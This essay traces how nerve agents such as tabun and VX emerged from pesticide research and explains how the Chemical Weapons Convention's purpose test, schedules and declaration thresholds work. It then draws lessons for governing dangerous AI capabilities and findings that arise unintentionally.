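# Governing dangerous AI capabilities that arise by accident: what chemical arms control offers

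## How does harmless research end up producing weapons?

Nerve agents are among the most lethal chemical weapons, and they came out of the search for better insecticides. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, made the first one, tabun, in December 1936. British chemists discovered the forerunner of another, VX, in the early 1950s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, governs such substances, and its drafters had to allow for pesticides and nerve agents sharing much the same chemistry. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. Their systems can turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody intended, and research with harmless aims can reveal dangerous knowledge. The chemical cases are older, so historians have had time to work out how each accidental discovery became a weapon.

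### Tabun

Schrader wanted a synthetic insecticide cheaper than nicotine, according to Simon Cotton's *Nerve gas*. IG Farben had put him in charge of its insecticide programme in 1934. He worked through one family of fluorine compounds after another and reached compounds containing phosphorus in 1935, according to *The Rise of CB Weapons*, a 1971 history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). On 23 December 1936 he obtained tabun, a clear, colourless liquid that killed every leaf louse it touched, even in very dilute solution. Vapour from a tiny spill dimmed his sight until he could hardly read by electric light, and he and his assistant had to stop work for three weeks. Tests on mammals then ruled tabun out as a commercial product.

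This was not entirely a fluke. Nerves pass signals to one another with a chemical called acetylcholine, and an enzyme, cholinesterase, clears it away after each signal. Tabun and its relatives, the organophosphorus compounds, block the enzyme, so the signal never stops, and a person with a lethal dose convulses and suffocates within minutes. Insects have the same enzyme, so a chemist who wants to kill insects and spare mammals has to search among the same molecules as a chemist who wants to kill people. Schrader was looking for an insect poison, and the one he found was also highly toxic to people.

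German law seems to have required IG Farben to tell the army. SIPRI cites a 1935 decree under which inventors had to report anything of possible military significance to the Ministry of War. Meyer and Thippeswamy (2025), in *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, also refer to a Reich ordinance of 1935, and Jeffrey Lockwood, who wrote a history of insects in warfare, mentions a Nazi decree to the same effect. None of them quotes it, so its exact scope and penalties are less certain than its existence. Such a decree would fit with other rules and proposals described by von Knieriem, an IG Farben defendant at Nuremberg, in the Mazal Library's transcript, *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*. He testified about a Prussian proposal of 1933 that would have made it treason to pass a defence invention abroad without first offering it to the German authorities.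 He also described an older law that allowed patents of military interest to go unpublished, and said England and France had similar rules. As a defendant, he had reason to make his firm's secrecy look ordinary, but Britain did later keep a secret patent on VX.

The army received a sample of tabun in May 1937 and immediately saw its value. The patent applications became secret. Schrader went to Berlin to demonstrate the substance on animals, and the army gave him a new laboratory, where in 1938 he found sarin, which was even more toxic. A full-scale tabun factory opened at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, in April 1942 and made some 12,000 tons by early 1945. Concentration camp inmates had to work there with insufficient protection, as Schmaltz (2017) documents in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany*. Germany never used its nerve agents in the war.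 The Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn found a third one, soman, in 1944, but he was working for the army, so this discovery was not an accident.

### Amiton and VX

After the war, chemical companies in Europe and the United States took up Schrader's compounds, and in 1952 and 1953 at least three of them independently found a new group of compounds that was very good at killing mites. One of these was amiton, developed by Ranajit Ghosh and J. F. Newman at Plant Protection Limited, a subsidiary of the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI).

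Amiton probably reached Porton Down, the British government's chemical warfare laboratory, in late 1952 or early 1953, according to a case study by Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer in Tucker's *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010), which draws on the government's papers. ICI only began selling the compound, under the name Tetram, in 1954, and withdrew it around 1958 because it was too poisonous to people and passed too easily through the skin. Short accounts usually reverse this order and say that the military picked amiton up after it proved too toxic to sell. In fact, the same molecule was both a farm product and a military secret for several years. In 1955 ICI even placed a production contract for it with Nancekuke, a government plant in Cornwall that made nerve agents for the military.

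The government asked industry for toxic compounds, and nothing in this account suggests that ICI had a legal duty to hand over amiton. By early 1952 Porton's advisers had decided that modifying the German agents further would yield little of value, and one official had already complained that success depended largely on luck. The Ministry of Supply wrote to the chemical industry's trade association in January 1951, and directly to a long list of firms in July 1953, requesting details of any new compound that was unusually toxic. The 1953 circular said the ministry needed the details to plan protective measures, an explanation McLeish and Balmer call disingenuous. In one of the July letters, the ministry thanked ICI for its last item, which was now "well within the barbed wire fence". Because companies worried about their trade secrets, the ministry gave each compound a code number and kept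 the maker's name from Porton. Amiton, or something extremely close to it, became C11.

Britain told its American and Canadian allies in May 1954. By 1957 Porton's chemists had made more than 200 compounds that blocked the enzyme, and they thought Edgewood Arsenal, the American laboratory, had probably examined more. VX came out of this search, and Cotton credits Porton with developing it. The US Army chose it for large-scale production in February 1957 and had a factory running at full scale in April 1961. By then Britain had given up its plans to mass-produce nerve agents. In 1997 the United States declared 4,032 metric tons of VX.

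McLeish and Balmer conclude that military "pull" mattered as much as industrial "push" in turning amiton into a weapon, and that its toxicity alone was not enough. Their best evidence is that other companies had little to offer. Shell and Glaxo both replied that they designed their compounds to have low toxicity to mammals, so they rarely made what Porton wanted. A company would normally have abandoned a very poisonous candidate, but Porton was looking for compounds that companies had rejected.

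I find no reason to doubt that for amiton, but the argument has a limit.

Porton had been searching for years without success until chemists with no interest in weapons supplied a new type of molecule.

### Where a rule could have made a difference

Chemists developed tabun and amiton for civilian purposes, but both compounds had an unwanted toxicity to people. Both were then reported to the state and led to weapons programmes. A rule at any of these steps might have changed the outcome, though some rules would have been far more burdensome than others.

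Banning the research would have been hopeless. Nobody in 1934 knew enough to write a ban, and organophosphorus compounds were later used as pesticides, flame retardants and lubricants.

The next opportunity came with the toxicity tests, when only the company knew how toxic its compound was. Some companies already had an informal rule to stop work if a compound proved too toxic. Fisons Pest Control told the ministry in 1957 that exceptional toxicity to mammals "is the signal for doing no further work on the subject". Such a rule is easy to follow and keeps a company from refining a poison by mistake, but the test result stays on file, available to anyone who later asks for it.

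The German decree shows that a reporting duty is not a safety measure in itself. The decree worked exactly as intended, and Britain got the same result with polite letters. In both countries, the reports went to the people with the strongest interest in using the discoveries, and no rule limited what they could do next.

International law at the time restricted only the final step. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but, as Meyer and Thippeswamy point out, did not address making or storing them. Producing twelve thousand tons of tabun therefore did not violate it.

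The Chemical Weapons Convention ("the Convention") moved the prohibition back to the start of the weapons programme. 130 countries signed it in 1993, and it came into force in 1997. It bans developing, making, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. Under its purpose test, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chemicals on three lists, called schedules, are subject to declarations and inspections. Amiton is now on one of these lists, as Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues (2025) note in *History of Organophosphorus Compounds*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the declarations and inspections.

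Under these rules ICI could still have invented amiton, but Porton could not lawfully have turned it into a weapon. McLeish and Balmer think the law is right to intervene at that step. They argue that chemists can invent chemicals a fixed list doesn't cover, and that intent may be easier to govern than people assume. The amiton case rather favours their view, because a ministry that writes to dozens of firms leaves a record of what it is looking for. Intent would have been harder to detect in the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made small quantities of VX for assassinations in the mid-1990s, because it was not corresponding with a trade association.

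### Accidents in AI research

Amiton is a clear example of dual use, which means it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. The term could apply to nearly everything, including a hammer, as Tucker points out, so he counts only innovations that would add to the destructive power already available. AI needs a similar filter, since almost any competent system could help somebody do some harm.

The systems that matter most here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Rather than programming each ability, developers train a model on an enormous body of text and other data, then on many kinds of task, and find out afterwards much of what it can do. They do this through capability evaluations, in which the model attempts a set of tasks and testers score the results. Some tasks are deliberately harmful, such as breaking into a practice computer network, because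 the testers want to know whether the model could do such things outside a test.

Capability evaluations play roughly the same role as Schrader's tests on mammals, and they too can miss dangers that nobody tests for. Chemists first made the organophosphorus compound TEPP in 1854, but according to Boczkowski and colleagues, nobody discovered its toxicity until around 1940. In 1958, Porton's staff visited a firm that screened its compounds by feeding them to rats but did not test them on skin, the route that made amiton so dangerous.

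AI research can accidentally produce both unplanned capabilities and hazardous findings. An unplanned capability is something a model can do that its developers did not set out to train. For example, a model trained to repair software may turn out to be good at attacking it as well. A hazardous finding is dangerous knowledge that the research turns up, such as a flaw in a cipher that banks rely on.

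A well-known hazardous finding in biology also came from pest control. In 2001, Australian researchers working on a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus made it highly lethal, even to vaccinated mice. Mousepox is a close relative of smallpox. The researchers debated whether to publish the result, and did. Tucker adds that a paper in the same journal three years earlier had made the result predictable, so withholding it might have improved safety less than it seemed to.

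Unplanned capabilities and hazardous findings may need different rules because they spread differently. An unplanned capability stays with the model. As long as the developer keeps the model on its own computers, it can restrict who uses the model, train it further, test it again or switch it off. If the developer lets anyone download the model, it loses most of that control. A hazardous finding can fit on a page, and it can still spread after the model that produced it is switched off. ICI took Tetram off the market in 1958, but by then British, American and Canadian laboratories had the chemistry, and by the end of the decade it had reached the Soviet Union and France. Between 1960 and 1972, chemists in seven countries published on the V-agents, the family that includes VX.

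Findings also raise a disclosure problem that capabilities often do not. People who depend on a broken cipher need to know it is broken so they can replace it, but each person told could also exploit the weakness or leak it. A rule for models would mostly concern access and safeguards, whereas the hard part of governing findings is deciding who should be told and how soon.

The Convention's drafters were dealing with substances that somebody has to make, store and transport. An AI model is software, and a finding may be only an idea. Could a ban on hostile purposes, backed by lists of items that people must declare and open to inspection, still govern dangerous AI capabilities and findings that emerge from research done without harmful intent?

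## What does the chemical weapons treaty forbid when it bans purposes instead of substances?

Under Article I of the Convention, member states must never develop, produce, stockpile, use or transfer chemical weapons, which Article II defines. Article I also forbids them to make military preparations to use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do what the treaty forbids.

Members of the convention undertake "never under any circumstances" to do what it prohibits. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* interprets this as ruling out the use of chemical weapons in civil wars and purely domestic conflicts, and even in retaliation for a chemical attack. The Geneva Protocol covered only international wars, and many countries that joined it kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

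### The purpose test

Article II uses broad definitions instead of a list of weapons. A toxic chemical is any chemical that, by acting on life processes, can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or incapacitate them temporarily, regardless of its origin or how it is made. This includes insecticides, since insects are animals, as well as chlorine and anaesthetics. The article also covers precursors, which are any chemicals that react at any stage in making a toxic one.

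Paragraph 1(a) then turns all of these into chemical weapons, with one exception. Written out as a rule, it looks like this:

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

A chemical counts as a weapon if it fails either condition. A spoonful of ordinary pesticide bought to poison a neighbour fails (a), although the amount is tiny. A tonne of sarin that a state keeps for medical research fails (b), even if the state really intends to do the research.

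Paragraph 9 gives the permitted purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a way of fighting, such as fuels and lubricants;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls condition (b) the "principle of consistency". Both the type and the amount of a chemical must fit the permitted purpose. The U.S. government gives the example of using nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners. Capturing prisoners is law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it in any quantity.

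Shells and other devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons too, even when empty. A state therefore cannot avoid the ban by storing its chemicals and shells separately.

### Why prohibition is the default

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the purposes for which toxic chemicals are allowed and prohibits all others. In *What is a chemical weapon?*, on the site The Trench, the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders stresses that prohibition is the treaty's default. The Convention never defines a hostile purpose, so nobody can look for a gap in the definition. A government that holds a toxic chemical has to show that its activity fits one of the permitted categories. One of these, "other peaceful purposes", is broad, but a government would find it hard to justify a nerve agent stockpile under it.

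The same approach covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. According to the U.S. government, the chemical definition is meant to cover all toxic chemicals, "known and unknown, and future", that have no permitted justification. Such a chemical meets the definition as soon as someone makes it, without being added to a list. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, used this point to reject a common belief that the treaty did not cover the novichoks, a family of Soviet nerve agents. He wrote that the treaty's lists were "never intended to be, and never could be, comprehensive". The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already used a similar purpose-based formula for germs and toxins.

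A recent murder allegation shows how the rule applies to a poison the treaty doesn't list. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs. The *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, describes the poisoning as a Russian breach of the Convention. Epibatidine is not on the treaty's lists, which name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but a poison doesn't have to be listed for its use to be a breach. Russia had attributed the death to natural causes, so the dispute is about what happened. If the governments are right, the epibatidine was clearly a chemical weapon.

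### A few grams of something new

Suppose a pesticide laboratory makes a few grams of a promising compound, tests it, and finds that it is a new nerve agent that belongs to no listed family. Schrader was in roughly this position when he discovered tabun.

The laboratory has done nothing wrong. Its chemists were trying to make an insecticide, and research takes a few grams, so the compound meets both conditions and is not a weapon, even though it is a toxic chemical. Article II also allows for accidents on a factory scale. A plant does not become a weapons factory just because it produces a poison as an unavoidable by-product, provided that the poison makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output and the plant is open to inspection.

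Whether the sample stays lawful depends on what the laboratory does next.

Destroying the sample would be prudent, but the purpose test does not require the laboratory to do so, because the duty to destroy applies only to chemical weapons. The laboratory could instead keep the vial in a locked freezer for further research. The first two articles do not oblige it to tell anyone what it has found.

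A project can look for an antidote under the treaty, because protection and medicine are both permitted purposes, and a few grams of the agent would be enough for much of the work. If the project grows, its purpose becomes harder to judge, because defenders and attackers both need to know how much of the agent kills and how quickly it gets through skin. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), acknowledges that someone must determine the intent behind such a programme and that governments cannot always agree on it.

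The two articles contain no rule about publishing dangerous results. A journal paper is not a chemical, a munition or a piece of equipment, so it cannot be a chemical weapon, and printing a formula does not transfer one. The only provision left that might apply is Article I's ban on assisting anyone "in any way" with a forbidden activity. That would presumably cover a chemist who sent the recipe to a known weapons programme. It is hard to apply the ban to a paper written for other pesticide chemists, even if people in a weapons programme later read it. The open papers on V-agents from the 1960s would probably have been lawful under these articles.

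Storing 50 kilograms of the new agent would fail condition (b). V-agents kill in milligram doses, and if the new agent took ten milligrams, 50 kilograms would contain five million fatal doses. No laboratory needs that much for research, and the compound is too poisonous to sell as a pesticide. The stock would therefore be a chemical weapon even if the director said it was all for research. The answer would change if the compound had a real commercial use. When amiton was on sale as a pesticide in the mid-1950s, 50 kilograms of it in a warehouse would have been ordinary stock.

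Finally, the laboratory could hand its few grams to an army. Whether that is legal depends on the army's purpose. A defence laboratory that tests gas masks could lawfully accept the sample. But if the army wants a weapon, the sample is already a chemical weapon, and handing it over is a banned transfer.

The laboratory may not know whether the state wants a sample for protection or for a weapon. In 1953, Britain's Ministry of Supply told companies that it wanted details of toxic compounds to plan protective measures. A company deceived in this way today could fairly argue that it had intended only protection, but the state would still be in breach because it would be holding the sample for a weapon. The Convention binds states, and a company answers only to the national law that its government passes to carry it out.

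### When research becomes development

Article I bans the development of chemical weapons, while Article II permits research. The Convention does not define "develop". The best clue is in Article III, which requires states to declare any site used since 1946 "primarily for development of chemical weapons", including laboratories and test sites. Development can therefore happen in a laboratory, before anyone builds a factory.

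Under the purpose test, prohibited development does not begin at a fixed stage of the work. Schrader tested tabun on mammals to find out whether IG Farben could sell it. If an army laboratory had run the same tests to find a lethal compound, they would have been weapons development from the first animal. Permitted work becomes development when a chemist continues with a compound because it kills people, which would normally be a reason to drop it.

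Nobody outside the laboratory can observe that decision directly, so an investigator would have to look for work that makes sense only for a weapon, such as studies of how long the agent stays usable in a shell or how a bomb would disperse it. Article I makes this a little easier by also banning military preparations. The U.S. government reads that phrase as covering planning, organisation and training, and explains that the drafters added it to make a secret or sudden build-up harder.

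Still, the evidence can come very late. In July 2026, more than two years after Navalny's death, Britain sanctioned two Russian research staff for their part in developing the frog toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*.

### What quantity can show

Condition (b) is useful in practice because an inspector can measure quantity, whereas intent is hard to see. It works well for nerve agents because their permitted uses require very little of the chemical.

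Counting stocks hardly works for chlorine, because an inspector could do it all year without noticing that enough for an attack had gone missing. Industry produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes a year, according to The Trench. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a history from the European Union's security studies institute, says German forces released about 160 tonnes at Ypres in April 1915, in the attack that opened modern chemical warfare. The world now consumes that much chlorine roughly every ninety seconds.

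Zanders thinks these volumes make any system of chlorine inspections impossible. He adds that none of the Convention's negotiators expected anyone to use chlorine as a weapon again, and they left it off the lists. But investigators had to look into its use after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, and people kept asking whether chlorine was really a chemical weapon. Under the purpose test, it is one when somebody releases it to hurt people.

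The quantity of a chemical is generally good evidence of intent only when the chemical has few lawful uses. Chlorine is widely used, including to treat drinking water, so proving that someone meant it as a weapon takes other evidence, such as how it reached the site. A cylinder rigged to burst over a street is evidence of that purpose whatever its size.

### Police, gas and the 2021 decision

Police forces use tear gas, so the drafters had to leave room for it, but they kept it subject to the purpose test. Chayes, Meselson and Smith point out in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical, and the test applies to it like any other. Police may fire a canister of tear gas at a riot, but Article I forbids an army to use the same canister as a method of warfare.

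The exception permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that the police may use toxic chemicals other than tear gas for other jobs. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre with a chemical that acts on the central nervous system. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement carried by LatestLY.

Freeing hostages is plainly law enforcement, so if there was a breach, it must have been of condition (b), on the grounds that a drug pumped into a crowded theatre was the wrong type of chemical for a rescue.

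The member states took nineteen years to settle whether law enforcement could use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. On 1 December 2021 they voted by 85 to 10 that such use is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The reasoning in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) is mostly about dose. OPCW (2021) explained in announcing the vote that opioids such as fentanyl can be safe when doctors control how much each patient gets. An aerosol has to work fast, but it spreads unevenly and people react to it differently, so a concentration that quickly knocks out a gunman may kill a hostage beside him.

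The decision covers only aerosols used for law enforcement, so it does not restrict hospitals or drug companies, and it does not address drugs that police might inject. It is also based on the current state of science, which the OPCW's scientific advisers must keep under review.

Russia voted against the decision on police spraying drugs at people. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He said there were about 10,000 such substances and noted that farming and medicine use them. This objection is weak, because the decision does not restrict their use in farming or medicine.

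Russia also had a better, procedural argument. A 2020 Russian paper, summarised in Dando (2020), called for definitions of terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and for a formal amendment of Article II. Instead, a majority vote settled what a permitted purpose includes. Supporters can reply that the vote left the text unchanged, because the type of chemical always had to fit the purpose and members were only applying that condition to a particular case. The reply seems right, but it means that a rule this general needs somebody with the authority to apply it, and governments that dislike the result will say that the rule has changed.

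### A burnt thumb in Pennsylvania

The purpose test has no minimum scale, which American courts had to deal with in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had got her best friend pregnant. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical on Amazon, and spread them on the friend's car, mailbox and door knob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb and rinsed it with water.

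Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, under a 1998 law that carries out the Convention and largely copies its definition. She pleaded guilty, reserving the right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence.

Under the purpose test, both chemicals were chemical weapons, because they could kill in a high enough dose and revenge is not a permitted purpose. The small amounts do not change this, because condition (a) has already failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* finds little doubt that a literal reading of the American law covered what she did. An appeals court upheld the conviction on that basis, although it remarked that the law made every kitchen cupboard "a potential chemical weapons cache".

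The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a federal weapons crime. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that, under the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a serious offence. The other three justices thought that the law plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no power to pass it in that form. One of them, Justice Scalia, objected that the majority had left a law whose exact limits nobody could determine.

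The Court interpreted only the American law and expressly declined to interpret the treaty. Bond's conduct probably falls under the Convention itself. Rietiker (2014), in *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court*, thinks so, and faults the majority for treating the treaty as if it were mainly about war. Ten chemical weapons experts, four of whom had helped negotiate the treaty, had already told the Court that the prohibition was comprehensive and applied in peacetime. Donovan (2013) filed their brief, *Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiators and Experts, Amici Curiae*. According to a summary quoted by the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against federal power, the experts also wanted the ban applied to individuals whatever their motive.

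However, Rietiker does not think Bond belonged in federal court. He considers the charge disproportionate, and the Convention leaves prosecutors free to ignore trivial cases. He also argues that a treaty's general duties, copied into a criminal statute, are too vague for a fair trial. He seems right, and this vagueness is a drawback of banning purposes. Governments can argue about a broad rule in The Hague for years, but a person who may go to prison needs to know in advance what is forbidden. Because the test sets no minimum level of harm, the judges had to find one themselves.

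### The purpose test in national law

Article VII of the Convention requires every member to ban its people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that these national laws must contain the treaty's full purpose test. If a country bans only the listed chemicals, someone who makes an unlisted nerve agent there may not be committing a weapons offence.

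Critics had good reason to worry about how states were applying the Convention. According to Sims, only 42 member states (28 per cent) had laws covering all the key areas in 2003. Of 86 states that answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 had no law to enforce any of the Article I duties. Pearson had already complained of a trend towards narrowing the Convention's scope. A U.S. government analysis had predicted that most members would use the lists to decide what counts as a chemical weapon, even though the lists do not define one. Zanders accuses Russia of relying on the lists in this way, including in its arguments about chlorine.

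The record had improved a good deal by July 2025, when 166 of the 193 members had reported passing laws and 130 had laws that covered everything the OPCW treats as an initial measure (OPCW, 2025). The other 27 had no law or had not reported one. The OPCW gives legislators a checklist that includes the definitions of toxic chemicals and permitted purposes, so a country that follows it will have the purpose test in its law.

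The comparison with 2003 is rough, because the categories may not match and the figures depend on what governments choose to report. A correct definition also doesn't guarantee that a customs officer or factory inspector will look beyond the lists. But most members have now passed the legislation the critics were asking for.

Some of these laws also bind the government's own scientists. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 covers public servants because campaigners insisted on a clause saying so. A chemist at Porton Down who tried to turn a pesticide into a weapon today could be prosecuted personally.

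## What do the treaty's lists of chemicals add, and how does a new poison get onto them?

The Convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, show factory managers which chemicals to report and help inspectors choose among the world's chemical plants. The purpose test, which covers every toxic chemical, does neither, but it still determines what counts as a weapon. The schedules, and the limits, declarations and inspections that go with them, are in two annexes to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the full text of the treaty.

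### Danger against usefulness

The negotiators sorted chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers high-risk chemicals with little or no civilian use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have served as weapons, or might, but that industry may make in bulk. All three lists also include precursors, many of them ordinary chemicals. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, mention thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical used in textile dyeing, and triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical used in cosmetics and cement.

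The guidelines for Schedules 1 and 3 both begin with chemicals that somebody has already made, stockpiled or used as weapons, so the amount of civilian use largely decides which schedule such a chemical goes on. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, yet it is on Schedule 3, under the lightest controls, because factories need it to make plastics. Amiton is on Schedule 2, under stricter controls, although no army is known to have used it.

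A chemical's schedule is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do, though a better guide to how suspicious a large stock of it would be.

Many entries describe a family of chemicals. One Schedule 1 entry covers sarin, soman and every other molecule built to the same pattern, so a weapons chemist can't escape the list by lengthening a side chain. A much broader entry on Schedule 2 covers any chemical with a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon, unless the chemical is already on Schedule 1. It exempts one insecticide, fonofos, by name. Entries like this can cover a compound before anyone has made it. The printed lists take up only five pages, but by the end of 2023 member states had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to India's National Authority CWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*.

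### The thresholds

The amounts below come from the treaty's Verification Annex, which contains the rules for declarations and inspections. BZ is a drug that incapacitates people, and PFIB is a poisonous industrial gas.

| Chemicals | A state must declare | Inspectors may visit | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Every facility making them, except laboratories making less than 100 g a year for research or medicine | Every declared facility | At most 1 tonne per country at any time, and at most 1 tonne acquired per year; transfers only to other members, with 30 days' notice |
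| Schedule 2: BZ | Sites handling more than 1 kg a year | Above 10 kg | Transfers only between members |
| Schedule 2: amiton and PFIB | Sites handling more than 100 kg a year | Above 1 tonne | Transfers only between members |
| Schedule 2: precursors | Sites handling more than 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes | Transfers only between members |
| Schedule 3 | Sites making more than 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes | Non-members must certify what they will use them for |
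| Unlisted organic chemicals | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year in total | Above 200 tonnes | None |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Sites with a plant making more than 30 tonnes of one a year | Above 200 tonnes at one plant | None |

"Handling" here means producing, processing or consuming. For Schedule 3 and the unlisted chemicals, only production counts.

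Schedule 1 changes what is lawful, as well as what a state must report. A state may make or keep these chemicals only for research, medicine or protection, not for industry or farming. Even if Schrader's tabun had been an excellent insecticide that farmers could spray safely, no company could sell it today. Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. A state may run one other facility for protective work, making up to 10 kilograms a year, and may approve more facilities for research and medicine, each with the same limit.

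The one-tonne ceiling is high. If ten milligrams of a nerve agent is a fatal dose, a tonne contains 100 million fatal doses. But the purpose test still applies, so a state can't hold a tonne just because the ceiling allows it.

For accidental discoveries, the exemption for small laboratories matters more. A university or company can make almost 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical each year for research without the state having to declare the laboratory or admit inspectors. At the same ten milligrams a dose, that is enough to kill nearly 10,000 people. The exemption does not cover laboratories working on protection, perhaps because their work is the hardest to distinguish from weapons research.

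The rules for unlisted chemicals are based on what a plant might be able to make. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, many also contain fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A factory that works with these elements therefore has some of the equipment and skills a weapons programme would need. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

At all the industrial sites in the table, inspectors must check in particular that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples, but the annex requires them to test for scheduled chemicals. An unlisted nerve agent would break the ban, but inspectors would not be looking for it. The OPCW has been trying to narrow this gap. In May 2026, an expert group proposed new categories for adding unlisted chemicals, including relatives of those on Schedules 2 and 3, to the databases that inspectors use on site (OPCW, 2026).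 This should help inspectors recognise close relatives of known weapons, but somebody still has to think of a chemical before it can be added.

### PFIB, a listed poison that nobody sets out to make

PFIB, or perfluoroisobutene, is a gas that forms as a by-product when factories make fluoromonomers, the building blocks of non-stick coatings and other fluoropolymers. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises exporters on trade controls, gives a workplace limit of 0.01 parts per million. It adds that chemists also use PFIB as a raw material, but a typical fluoropolymer plant disposes of it.

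Such a plant has no hostile purpose, so its PFIB is not a chemical weapon. But the treaty defines production as the formation of a chemical through a reaction and does not require that anybody wanted the chemical, so the PFIB still counts towards the 100-kilogram threshold for declaration. The threshold applies to the whole site's total. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) gives the example of three plants making 20, 25 and 15 kilograms of a chemical in this class, for a total of 60 kilograms, which is below the threshold.

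A company can't avoid a declaration by destroying the gas straight away. Under OPCW's *Waste Disposal* (1997), destroying a Schedule 2 chemical in a waste system counts as consuming it, and a site must declare that too if the amount is above the threshold.

Some by-products never reach a waste system because they form and react away inside the same pipes. The OPCW calls this captive use. In OPCW's *Understanding of the Concept of “Captive Use” in Connection with Declarations* (2004), member states decided that such a by-product still counts if it is stable enough to isolate, even if the plant never isolates it in normal operation. In OPCW's *Understandings Regarding Declarations Under Article VI and Part VII and Part VIII* (2003), they had already exempted chemicals that exist so briefly that nobody could isolate them, even by rebuilding the plant or stopping the process.

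The duty to declare thus depends on whether someone could draw the poison off, whatever the company intends. This is a sensible test, since a plant's owners may change their minds, or an employee may intend to misuse the poison.

Members extended the captive-use rule to Schedule 1 chemicals in 2005. According to OPCW's *Understanding Relating to the Concept of “Captive Use” in Connection with Declarations* (2005), their scientific advisers knew of no factory where captive use of these chemicals occurred, but members thought it might occur in future.

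Concentration matters as well, because a poison is harder to recover from a weak mixture. The rule in OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A* Chemicals* (2009) exempts mixtures containing 1 per cent or less of PFIB. Between 1 and 10 per cent, a mixture is exempt only if the yearly amount of PFIB stays below the inspection threshold of one tonne. Above 10 per cent, the ordinary 100-kilogram threshold applies. Here is how that works for four imaginary waste streams, alongside the current American rule:

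| Waste in a year | PFIB in it | OPCW guidelines | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes at 4% | 0.8 tonnes | Exempt | Exempt |
| 40 tonnes at 4% | 1.6 tonnes | Declare | Exempt |
| 400 tonnes at 0.8% | 3.2 tonnes | Exempt | Exempt |
| 40 tonnes at 20% | 8 tonnes | Declare | Declare |

The third stream contains twice as much PFIB as the second but is exempt because it is so dilute. A company can measure the concentration directly or calculate it from other plant data.

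Members took twelve years after the treaty entered into force to agree on these limits, and national laws have been slow to follow. Until July 2023, American companies did not count PFIB in mixtures below 30 per cent, so the 8 tonnes in the fourth stream would have gone undeclared. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) lowered the cut-off to 10 per cent. The cut-off could go no lower because in 1998 Congress had prohibited routine reporting and inspection of mixtures below that level. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had adopted the limits, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025).

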